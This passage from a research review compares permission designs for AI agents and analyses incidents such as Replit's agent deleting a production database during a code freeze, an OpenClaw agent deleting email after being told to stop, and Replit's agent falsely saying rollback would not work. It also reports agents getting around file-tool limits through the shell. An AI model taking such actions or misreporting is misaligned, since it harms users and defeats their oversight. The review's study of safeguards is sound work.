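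Wang and colleagues would rather improve human review than remove it, for example by asking users only about risky actions. Claude Code's auto mode already does something similar, going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These prompts are rarer and more likely to concern something dangerous, so people may read them more carefully, but no one seems to have tested this. In the planted-command experiment, Anthropic compared its reviewer only with people answering prompts, whereas *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also tested rules that users set in advance.

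Automated review can reduce harm without making users' beliefs more accurate. A permission prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do, but the user may not see an action that an automated reviewer allows. The agent's effective access also remains broad, because the reviewer sometimes allows actions it should block. A user who thinks the agent can't send private files would be wrong even if the reviewer blocked nine out of ten attempts.

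So it matters that users can see what the reviewer decides for them. Michael and Roesner argue that products must be transparent about when and how they use a model to make permission decisions. Claude Code lets users display the reviewer's default rules and add their own, but they have to know to look for them. A record of past decisions could also go unnoticed if users had to seek it out, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. More people would probably see a short summary at the end of each task that listed what the reviewer had blocked and what it had allowed outside the project folder.

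## Permission designs tried with agent users

Besides relying on automated review, users could avoid constant prompts by setting rules in advance, choosing how far each approval extends, or checking an agent's changes after it has finished. Researchers tried designs of all these kinds in 2025 and 2026. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that compared approving every action, automated review and standing rules on the same tasks.

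### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan recruited US residents through a user-testing service, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry and analysed results from 113 people. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it handled their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. In the other 7, the assistant overreached by trying to phone the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and announce the trip publicly.

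Participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

- **Approving every action.** These 34 people chose "Allow" or "Deny" for all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** Before the study, a model had judged each action against the user's task. It let 8 actions run and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Standing rules.** These 35 people first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories, such as adding the trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

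Every group saw the same plain descriptions, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", so clearer wording can't explain the differences between groups.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
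| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

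People who reviewed each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about −0.7, meaning they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approving.

The automated reviewer in this experiment could only allow an action or ask about it, unlike Claude Code's reviewer, which can block one. It asked about every overreach action, and people still approved nearly half of them. Blocking the 10 actions it asked about would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

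This group also provides some early evidence on whether people examine prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. They answered 10 prompts, most of them about overreach, instead of 18, and Yan had told them the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They refused slightly less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. But participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue to build up in any group.

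### Why people's own rules protected them less

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

There were 245 overreach actions across the group. The rules blocked 31, let 15 run and sent 199 to the user, who approved 133 and refused 66. So the user had approved 133 of the 148 that ran.

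If these people had refused prompts as often as those asked to approve every action, the design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as asking for approval of every action. That estimate is a little high, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it and would probably have refused them. Still, most of the shortfall arose when people answered prompts.

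Yan's data don't show why they approved so much. People who had already set rules may have felt they had dealt with the risk, or may have taken a prompt as a sign that their safeguards were working. Some approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants answered two sample questions about each category. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a sample question about an overreach action but was later prompted about it because their rule was "ask". Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

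Participants preferred "ask" partly because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for sending would have stopped the public announcement but also the reply to a dinner invitation. In the private information category, however, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have had no downside for participants. Even so, 23 of 35 chose "ask" there. That was reasonable because they couldn't have known what the assistant would try, but most of them then let it read their bank transactions and private messages. Even participants with firm views often avoided firm rules. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "never" to both sample questions in a category or "do it automatically" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of these.

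Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Yan defined overreach by the task, and users may not mind an action that goes beyond it. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 allowed the call to the airport, and many probably thought it was a good idea. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

The groups may also not have been comparable. Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited 19 more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. Without them, the differences were larger, at 25.0 points from approving every action and 19.0 from automated review, so the extra recruits don't explain the result. But only 16 people in the standing-rules group had been randomly assigned, against 34 and 44 in the other groups. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of each condition. People asked to set rules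 may have been more likely to quit, and those who stayed may have differed from those in the other groups.

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything, but the 13-second saving could easily be due to chance. The saving could grow over weeks of use, because people would set the rules only once.

Participants reported similar levels of control in all three conditions, and their ratings of how clearly they understood what each decision allowed didn't reliably differ. The people who let through the most overreach therefore felt about as well informed and in control as everyone else. Yan didn't test whether participants correctly understood what their rules allowed.

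For the experiment, Yan decided in advance which category each action belonged to, but a real product has to classify tools that other people wrote. Yan also built a system in which a model classifies each tool from its name and description. In a test with 120 tools, "never" rules would have missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4%. Asking the user about uncertain cases would have reduced the misses to 11%, with unnecessary interruptions for 7%. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower. But someone who chose "never" for deletion could understand the rule and still underestimate the agent's access if the system misclassified a tool that deletes things.

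Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the agent could also offer a rule for that recipient alone.

### Approvals with a boundary

A typical permission prompt for a tool server offers "allow once" or "always allow", and the second covers everything the tool can do. Someone who always allows file searches because the agent is looking through a sales folder has also allowed it to search the rest of the disk. ConLeash, the system described in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds choices between these two to the prompt, such as a rule that covers only the one file, its folder or a larger part of the project.

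It describes each tool call by four properties: the source of the data (s), its destination (d), its sensitivity (τ) and the effects of the call (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call falls within an earlier approval only if all four properties do:

(s, d, τ, E) ⊑ (s′, d′, τ′, E′) if and only if s ⊑ s′, d ⊑ d′, τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

The right-hand side of the first expression is the approval. For locations, ⊑ means "is no broader than", so a file falls within its folder and the folder within the disk. For sensitivity and effects, ⊆ means the approval includes everything the call involves.

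Suppose Ana lets her assistant always read ordinary files in a School folder. It can then open the next letter there without asking. ConLeash asks her again if the assistant tries to delete a letter, because her approval doesn't cover that effect. It also asks if the assistant tries to open her passport scans, because her approval doesn't cover their source or sensitivity. Each time, she can refuse or approve a wider boundary. When several rules cover a call, the most specific one applies. If the most specific rules conflict, ConLeash asks her.

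ConLeash also lets users write limits in plain language, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients, and turns them into rules that later approvals can't override. It tracks sensitive data across steps, so it should still block an agent that compresses a private file and then tries to email the archive.

Ana's written limit would therefore have more force here than in the chat. A model translates each limit and tool call into ConLeash's terms, but a conventional program makes the decision. The same translated call always gets the same decision under the same rules, although a bad translation can lead to a wrong one.

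In its developers' test on 984 sequences of tool calls, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. It caught all 1,440 calls that crossed an earlier boundary and 341 of the 356 that broke a written limit. It couldn't enforce a written ban on adding outsiders to calendar events, because its rule language couldn't distinguish internal from external email addresses.

ConLeash's developers had a model write the test sequences, and they worked out the right answers by simulating the program's own procedure. The test therefore shows that the program applies its definition of a boundary reliably, but not that the definition matches what users want.

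They also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash caught 278. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only 6, but it looks for dangerous actions, and many of the crossings may have been harmless. ConLeash would have flagged nearly one call in five, or more than five per session. It caught one agent deleting a folder in a different project from the one it was working in, but many of its other prompts might have felt unnecessary.

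### What 16 people did with bounded approvals

The developers then tried ConLeash with 16 people who had varying experience of AI agents. Thirteen said they used "always allow" just to stop the prompts. Each person responded to recorded tool calls in six tasks, three with ordinary prompts and three with ConLeash. In four of the six tasks, the agent eventually went beyond the request. In one of these, it sent a project update to a client as asked, then emailed confidential revenue figures to two people at other companies.

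Participants chose "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Every lasting approval in ConLeash had a boundary, which makes the higher rate less concerning. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of the tool calls run without a prompt. Participants also rated ConLeash as less disruptive, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

The study recorded every decision, but *Options, Not Clicks* doesn't report how often people refused when the agent crossed a boundary. So we can't tell whether they stopped the revenue figures from going out. When prompted, they could have approved that email and widened the boundary to cover similar ones. In Yan's experiment, most of the overreach that ran under standing rules came after the same kind of prompt.

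Participants felt they understood what they were authorising, with a median rating of 5 out of 5 for ConLeash and 4 for ordinary prompts. They were also more confident with ConLeash that later actions had stayed within what they intended (5 against 3). Nobody checked whether either belief was correct. An author ran each session by video call, which may have encouraged participants to favour the new design.

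At the end, the researchers asked participants about four situations in which an ordinary "always allow" later led to something the user hadn't intended. In each case, most participants said they hadn't expected the outcome, and the median concern was 5 out of 5. This suggests that people underestimate how much an unrestricted approval covers. However, every situation involved a bad outcome, so some of the reported surprise may have been disapproval.

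Participants also wrote 48 limits for three more tasks with a live agent, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. It couldn't interpret some vague instructions, such as "don't touch my photos". A product that lets users write limits should warn them when it can't enforce one, or they will rely on protection they don't have.

### Predicting the user's answer

An agent could avoid some permission prompts by predicting the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues tried this for decisions about sharing data with tools. They recruited 205 people online and asked each of them 20 permission questions about imagined tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested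 data that the task didn't need.

Participants often shared this unnecessary data. They shared it 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required it, and 38% of the time when they correctly thought it didn't. This is some evidence that understanding a request helps people decide what to share, although people who like to share may also be quicker to call data necessary. The figures also concern participants' understanding of what the task needed, not of what the agent could access.

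The predictor combines two methods. A language model predicts a person's next decision from their previous decisions and details such as their age group and attitude to privacy. A separate program finds people who made similar choices and uses their answers to make predictions, as an online shop's recommendation system does. The researchers added this program's most confident predictions to the language model's instructions.

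The combined predictor was right for 85.1% of 7,563 decisions, while a program that always shared would have been right for 69%. The predictor's accuracy was only 66.9% when it had no previous decisions to learn from, but it rose to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier questions, so the predictor seems to learn a person's preferences quickly.

It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people said they never wanted to share. It often withheld very sensitive data that people were willing to share, including payment details in 87.5% of such cases. It withheld travel history and employment details less often, and shared 28.6% of what people wanted to keep back.

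A product could act only on confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. At one threshold, the predictor was 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of decisions, so users would still make about three quarters of the decisions themselves.

The test by Wu and colleagues also used only "always" and "never" decisions, which made up about 45% of answers about data the tasks needed. It left out answers that applied only to the current request. Those were probably the hardest to predict, since they suggest that people expected their decision to depend on the circumstances.

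Even a perfect predictor would copy people's mistakes. If Ana often shares her passport number because she wrongly thinks a booking requires it, the predictor will learn to share it for her. Its accuracy measures how often it matches the user's choices, not whether those choices are good. The predictor could also widen the access gap, since Ana might not know which data it shares. Wu and colleagues recognise that users would need ways to revoke permissions and correct errors, but they didn't test a working assistant with these features.

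### Comparing designs on simulated users

Testing every design with people is slow and expensive. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that compares designs automatically using simulated users. They built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user.

In a comparison of six assistants, input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security. A model can't always manage without that input. For example, if someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, only the user may know whether the sender is a relative or a stranger. AI help with decisions could reduce users' mental effort, and designs need to allow for permission fatigue. None of the six assistants was best in every situation.

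One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, as ConLeash does. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For example, a user who approves sending reunion details to a cousin might not want the assistant to send that cousin the user's bank details.

Simulated users are useful for finding designs that fail even when people behave as expected. But they misread prompts, get tired or approve too much only to the extent that researchers build in those habits. A simulation also can't measure real mental effort or show what users would believe about an agent's access. Researchers could make simulated users more realistic by basing them on experiments like Yan's, in which people approved 40% to 67% of overreaching actions when asked.

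### Letting the user undo changes

Users would have less need to judge an action in advance if they could see its results and reverse them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether they could undo an action. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that makes this possible for an agent's changes to files. It sits between the agent and the disk and works in three ways:

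1. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area, leaving the original files alone. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted, and can accept or discard the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
2. It saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files have changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again.
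3. It applies access rules to files and folders. A rule can allow access, block it, permit only reading, or ask the user about all access or only about changes. The user can turn an answer to a prompt into a lasting rule.

YoloFS needs the access rules because it can't undo everything. Once an agent has read a password, restoring the file doesn't remove the password from the conversation.

YoloFS applies its rules to a file however the agent tries to reach it, including through a shell. If Ana's laptop ran YoloFS with a rule that blocked her files outside the Household folder, her belief that the assistant could open only that folder would be true, and she wouldn't have to learn anything about shells. YoloFS could thus narrow the access gap by making the agent's effective access match what a user already believes.

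Zhong and colleagues first tested recovery with 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a command meant to format code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

In the remaining three projects, Claude accepted the damage as part of the job. In one, a script copied the source code to a new location and then deleted the original folder, and Claude considered this normal. YoloFS was still holding the changes, so a user could have rejected them. But no users took part, and the researchers assumed that the final review would give someone a chance to notice the damage. People who approve prompts without reading them might also accept a long list of file changes without reading it.

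A further test covered 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Most of the reduction came from tasks inside the project folder, where YoloFS didn't need to prompt the user because changes could be undone later. Interruptions fell only slightly for files elsewhere.

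In this test, a script answered every prompt by allowing the action. The results therefore measure how often YoloFS would interrupt a user, but not whether the user would make good decisions. The count includes only interruptions that held up the agent, so it leaves out the time a user would spend on the final review.

YoloFS protects only files. If Ana's assistant sends a letter to the wrong person through her email account, discarding its file changes won't bring the message back. The assistant could also read a bill in the Household folder without asking and then send the contents through its mail tool. To prevent that, she would need limits on her email account or on where the assistant can send data, like those in ConLeash.

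The final review would be fairly easy to test with people. Researchers could add one harmful change to the list at the end of a real task and record who accepted it. They could then ask participants which files the agent had changed and which it could have read.

### Which outcomes the researchers tested

None of these evaluations asked users what an agent could access and checked their answers. Researchers who studied stated purposes on phones, narrower requests for account access and new browser warnings did test what people understood, at least about the request or warning they saw. For the agent designs, the only evidence on comprehension is people's ratings of their own understanding, and the only test of recovery involved agents instead of users.

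| Design | Comprehension | Decisions | Burden | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action (Yan) | Self-ratings only | People blocked 59.6% of overreach | 18 prompts | Not tested |
| Automated review that asks the user (Yan) | Self-ratings only | People blocked 53.9% of overreach | 10 prompts | Not tested |
| Standing rules (Yan) | Self-ratings only, with no reliable improvement | Worse: rules and people together blocked 39.6% of overreach | 10.9 prompts, but no reliable saving of time | Not tested |
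| Bounded approvals (*Options, Not Clicks*) | Higher self-ratings, but no test | More lasting approvals, all with boundaries; no figures on refusing overreach | People rated it less disruptive | Not tested |
| Predicted choices (Wu and colleagues) | Not tested | Predictions matched 85.1% of people's firm choices, including their mistakes | Not tested in use; confident predictions covered about a quarter of decisions | Not tested |
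| Six permission assistants (Brigham and colleagues) | Not tested with people | User input improved privacy and security in simulations | AI help reduced estimated effort in simulations | Not tested with people |
| Reversible file changes (Zhong and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested with people | Interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with a scripted user | The agent reversed damage in 8 of 11 projects; no test of users' final review |

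## How far misunderstanding of access explains agent incidents

Telling users more about what an agent can access will prevent an incident only if a misunderstanding of that access helped to cause it. Sometimes an agent does harm through access its user didn't know about, but sometimes it misuses access the user did know about. In the second case, a tighter limit, a more reliable model or a way to undo the damage would probably help more than a clearer explanation of the agent's access. Four widely reported incidents show how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether a misunderstanding contributed.

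### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software executives' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr lost records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, though it later recovered them. The agent deleted the database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing, and despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

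Lemkin seems to have been wrong about what the agent could reach. Software teams usually build and test on one database and keep customers' data in another, but Replit then used a single database for both. SaaStr writes that "we never thought" the two databases would be the same. It may have assumed they were separate or never considered the question. In either case, Lemkin had little reason to think that a mistake during development could destroy live data.

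He probably had fewer illusions about the freeze. The agent kept changing code during it, so he knew the agent could do things he had told it not to do. By the eleventh warning, he must have doubted that warnings would stop it.

A notice that the agent was working on live data would probably have helped, because it would have given Lemkin a reason to set up a second database. Replit instead removed the agent's access to live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically (Fortune, 2025). Published apps now use the production database, while the project editor still uses the development one. This separation also protects people who would never have read a notice. Wang, Li and Tian likewise blame a configuration that let the agent change production resources during development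 work.

After the deletion, the agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

### The OpenClaw agent and the lost instruction

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which she says she had told it to "confirm before acting". In another post, which Willison reproduces, Yue explained that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation to save space, and her instruction was lost. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 in the evening she told the agent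 to stop, but it carried on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue knew that the agent could delete her mail, or she wouldn't have told it to wait, but her mistake is less clear. She may have underestimated its access, thinking it couldn't delete anything until she agreed, or she may have understood its access but misjudged its reliability, thinking it could delete mail without her agreement but wouldn't. The second seems likelier for someone in her job, and she had clearly thought about how instructions affect the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she said she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files.

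More of the usual disclosure would probably have made little difference, because OpenClaw's documentation already described written guardrails as "soft guidance only". A message when the program dropped her instruction might have helped, if she had been watching. A harness rule requiring approval for every deletion would have been more reliable. The incident also appears in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where Yan adds that a user who steps in once an agent is running may be too late.

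### The AWS outage and Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, had an outage in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and was caused by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which had decided to delete and recreate the system.

Amazon rejects this explanation. In its public reply, it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon added that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task.

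Amazon offered this explanation to clear the agent of blame, but it comes close to describing an access gap. The statement doesn't specify who had expected the role to be narrower. If it was the engineer, they had underestimated what Kiro could do, but if it was whoever manages access at AWS, the engineer may have known exactly what the role allowed.

It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. But a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". If both statements are right, someone had probably changed the default.

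Both "user error" and "AI" seem to have contributed to the outage. A narrower role would probably have prevented it, and so would an agent that chose a less drastic repair. If the engineer was the one surprised, a summary of what the role allowed might have helped, although such summaries can be long and technical. A role limited to that one repair would have protected the service whatever the engineer believed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

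### Meta's Muse and the home address

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September 2026. Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming.

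According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), the seller had turned on a standing setting that let Muse answer buyers' Marketplace messages, but he expected it to ask for approval again before a visit. So he knew that it could send messages but was apparently wrong about what it could agree to in them. His one permission to reply seems to have covered accepting an offer, giving out an address and inviting a stranger over.

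Muse may also have broken its own rules. On 28 September, Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating whether the agent had overstepped its permissions. Constantin's *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) reports Meta's response that Muse usually asks for permission, which leaves unclear when it won't. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), executives said at the launch that Muse would require approval for more sensitive actions but let lower-risk ones go ahead if the user had already authorised them. They wanted to avoid asking so often that people approved by reflex. Most people would consider giving a stranger their address sensitive. Either Muse didn't treat it that way, or Robb's setting had already authorised it, or the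 safeguard failed.

If the setting did authorise it, disclosure would probably have helped Robb more than any of the others. A sentence beside the setting could have warned him that Muse might share his address and arrange visits without asking. He could then have told it to offer a public meeting place. A notification when Muse accepted the offer would also have given him time to cancel, even if he had misunderstood the setting.

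### Unknown access and broken limits

A user can know that an agent is able to do something and still be wrong about the conditions, so the four incidents don't divide neatly into cases where the user didn't know about the access and cases where the user knew about it and the agent misused it.

| Incident | Did the user know the agent could do this at all? | What limit did the user expect? |
|---|---|---|
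| Replit | Apparently not, because SaaStr didn't realise the live data was in the same database | No changes during the freeze |
| OpenClaw | Yes | No deletions until Yue agreed |
| Kiro | Unclear | Unclear, though the role was broader than someone expected |
| Muse | Partly, since Robb had let it answer buyers | Another approval before a visit |

Replit is the only fairly clear case of a user who didn't know what the agent could reach, though Kiro may be another. If a mistaken belief about a limit also counts as a misunderstanding of access, the number rises to three, perhaps four. Yue's case depends on whether she thought the agent couldn't act without her or only that it wouldn't. Asking her before the incident could have settled this, but researchers now have to guess from her posts.

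These incidents became famous partly because they were strange or embarrassing, so they are a poor guide to how often misunderstanding matters.

### What 290 reports of file damage contain

Zhong and colleagues, who designed the filesystem YoloFS to prevent damage from agents misusing files, collected 290 public reports of such misuse between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were issues filed on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. In 158 reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

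The researchers assigned causes to the model, the harness and the user's review of the agent's requests. One report could have several causes.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Share of 290 | Main forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | 58% | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Failed guardrails (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
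| User review | 105 | 36% | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

None of these categories shows what the user believed. Automatic approval is weak evidence of misunderstanding because users who chose it had generally accepted the risk to avoid the prompts. Uninformative prompts are better evidence.

Many reports in two other groups probably came from people with false beliefs. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around a limit on its file tools, and in 56, the model ignored or lost an instruction. Between 77 and 164 of the 290 reports (27% to 57%) belong to at least one of these two groups or the group with uninformative prompts. The range is wide because the published counts don't show how much the groups overlap. Even 77 could overstate how many reports involved a misunderstanding, because some people who reported a flaw had presumably gone looking for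 it.

Where the extent of the damage was known, 42% of the incidents and attacks harmed system files, personal files or secrets outside the project folder. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the folder where the user had set the agent to work, and most of those users must have known that the agent could change files there. For example, one agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

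Not knowing which files an agent could reach therefore probably didn't cause most of the reported damage. Wrongly trusting a limit or an instruction to hold may have been a more common cause, but the reports aren't enough to tell.

### What 695 incidents contain

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a much more varied set of incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed in its interaction with people. They defined agents broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 of the incidents (65%), the user was involved in each thing the agent did.

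They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, again allowing more than one per incident. The most common was "boundary violation", where an agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. It applied to 261 incidents (38%), of which 91 involved agents that took the lead and 170 involved agents with less autonomy.

The researchers earlier had a separate group for incidents in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access or do on their behalf. They merged it into boundary violation because in both groups the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. They don't report how many of the 261 came from the formerly separate group, so the 38% can't be used to estimate how often people misunderstood access.

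Their examples show how mixed the category is. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. This is a clear case of unknown access, and the false belief came from the chatbot itself. In another case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The journalist may have known that Operator could make purchases but not expected it to make one. A third example, in which an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, had nothing to do with access.

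Wang and colleagues use some likely cases of unknown access to illustrate other categories. A coding agent running in Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. It used a token issued for managing web domains that also allowed destructive changes to production systems. Wang and colleagues use this incident to show how little time people may have to intervene. They use Replit as an example of insufficient control and Yue's inbox as an example of a failed attempt to stop an agent. Kiro is their example of authority spreading beyond its original purpose, because it inherited the engineer's permissions and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production. Any of these incidents might also count among the 261, but someone looking for misunderstandings of access would have to reread all 695.

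### Why these shares aren't causal estimates

People can report only the harm they notice. In the file study, among cases where this was known, 83% of affected users noticed at once. In the 8% of cases where the user never found out, security researchers made the report. If an agent quietly read someone's tax returns and sent them to a stranger, there might be no report. Incidents caused by unknown access are probably more underreported than those with other causes, because people don't check whether an agent has used access they don't know it has.

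The way people report incidents also affects the evidence. Someone who files a bug report has more reason to describe what the product did wrong than to mention their own mistake. News coverage favours severe and unusual cases. Zhong and colleagues left out reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, although some of those users may not have understood what they were requesting.

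Searches also miss incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the repositories would contain about 230 more incidents that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, but the missing incidents could still change each category's share.

Because causes overlap, the shares don't measure how much responsibility each cause bears. The three shares in the file study add up to 169%. In the AWS outage, either a narrower role or a more cautious agent might have prevented all the harm, so it would make little sense to assign half the blame to the role's breadth and half to the agent's lack of caution.

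Incident records are weakest on what users believed the agent could access. Most reports omit these beliefs, and the rest rely on what people remember after something has gone wrong. A person who has just lost a database may sincerely recall having been sure it was safe, even if they weren't.

Even a perfect record of users' beliefs in every incident wouldn't show whether misunderstanding contributed, because researchers would also need to know what users believed in sessions that went smoothly. If 60% of users in both groups had misunderstood the agent's access, there would be no sign that the misunderstanding did any harm. The flagged Claude Code sessions described earlier can't provide this comparison, since Anthropic didn't record users' beliefs and the data left out sessions its systems hadn't flagged.

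### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how many cases of a disease they could prevent by removing one risk factor. Their measure is the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1)/RR

For agents, p is the share of incidents that involve a misunderstanding of access. RR, the relative risk, is the risk of an incident when the user misunderstands the agent's access, divided by the risk when the user doesn't.

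The formula can be derived from N incidents, of which pN involve a misunderstanding. If those users had understood the agent's access and nothing else had differed, their risk would have been RR times lower, so pN/RR incidents would still have happened. The number avoided is pN − pN/RR. Dividing by N gives the fraction avoided, p(1 − 1/RR), or p(RR − 1)/RR.

With invented values of p = 0.6 and RR = 2, the attributable fraction is 0.6 × 1/2, or 30%. The following sessions would produce those values:

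| | Sessions | Risk of an incident | Incidents | Incidents if everyone understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User misunderstands access | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 30 |
| User understands access | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 7,000 | | 100 | 70 |

Misunderstanding is present in 60 of the 100 incidents, but correcting it would prevent only 30, because the other 30 would have happened anyway.

The result depends heavily on RR, whose true value is unknown. With p still at 0.6, the attributable fraction is zero if RR is 1 and 48% if RR is 5. It can't exceed p, however large RR is. The result also depends on what counts as a misunderstanding. If the 27% to 57% range from the file study captured every misunderstanding, an RR of 2 would put the attributable fraction between 13% and 28%.

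A crude comparison could get RR badly wrong. Experienced developers may understand their agents' access better than beginners do, but they may also connect the agents to more valuable systems and let them run for longer. If these developers had more incidents as a result, misunderstanding would look harmless or even protective. Researchers would have to compare people who gave similar agents similar access for similar work. They can use the adjusted RR in the same formula, as long as p is still measured among the incidents.

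The attributable fractions of different causes can add up to more than 100%, for the same reason that the shares in the file study do. If misunderstanding explained 30% of incidents, the model and harness could still explain more than 70%.

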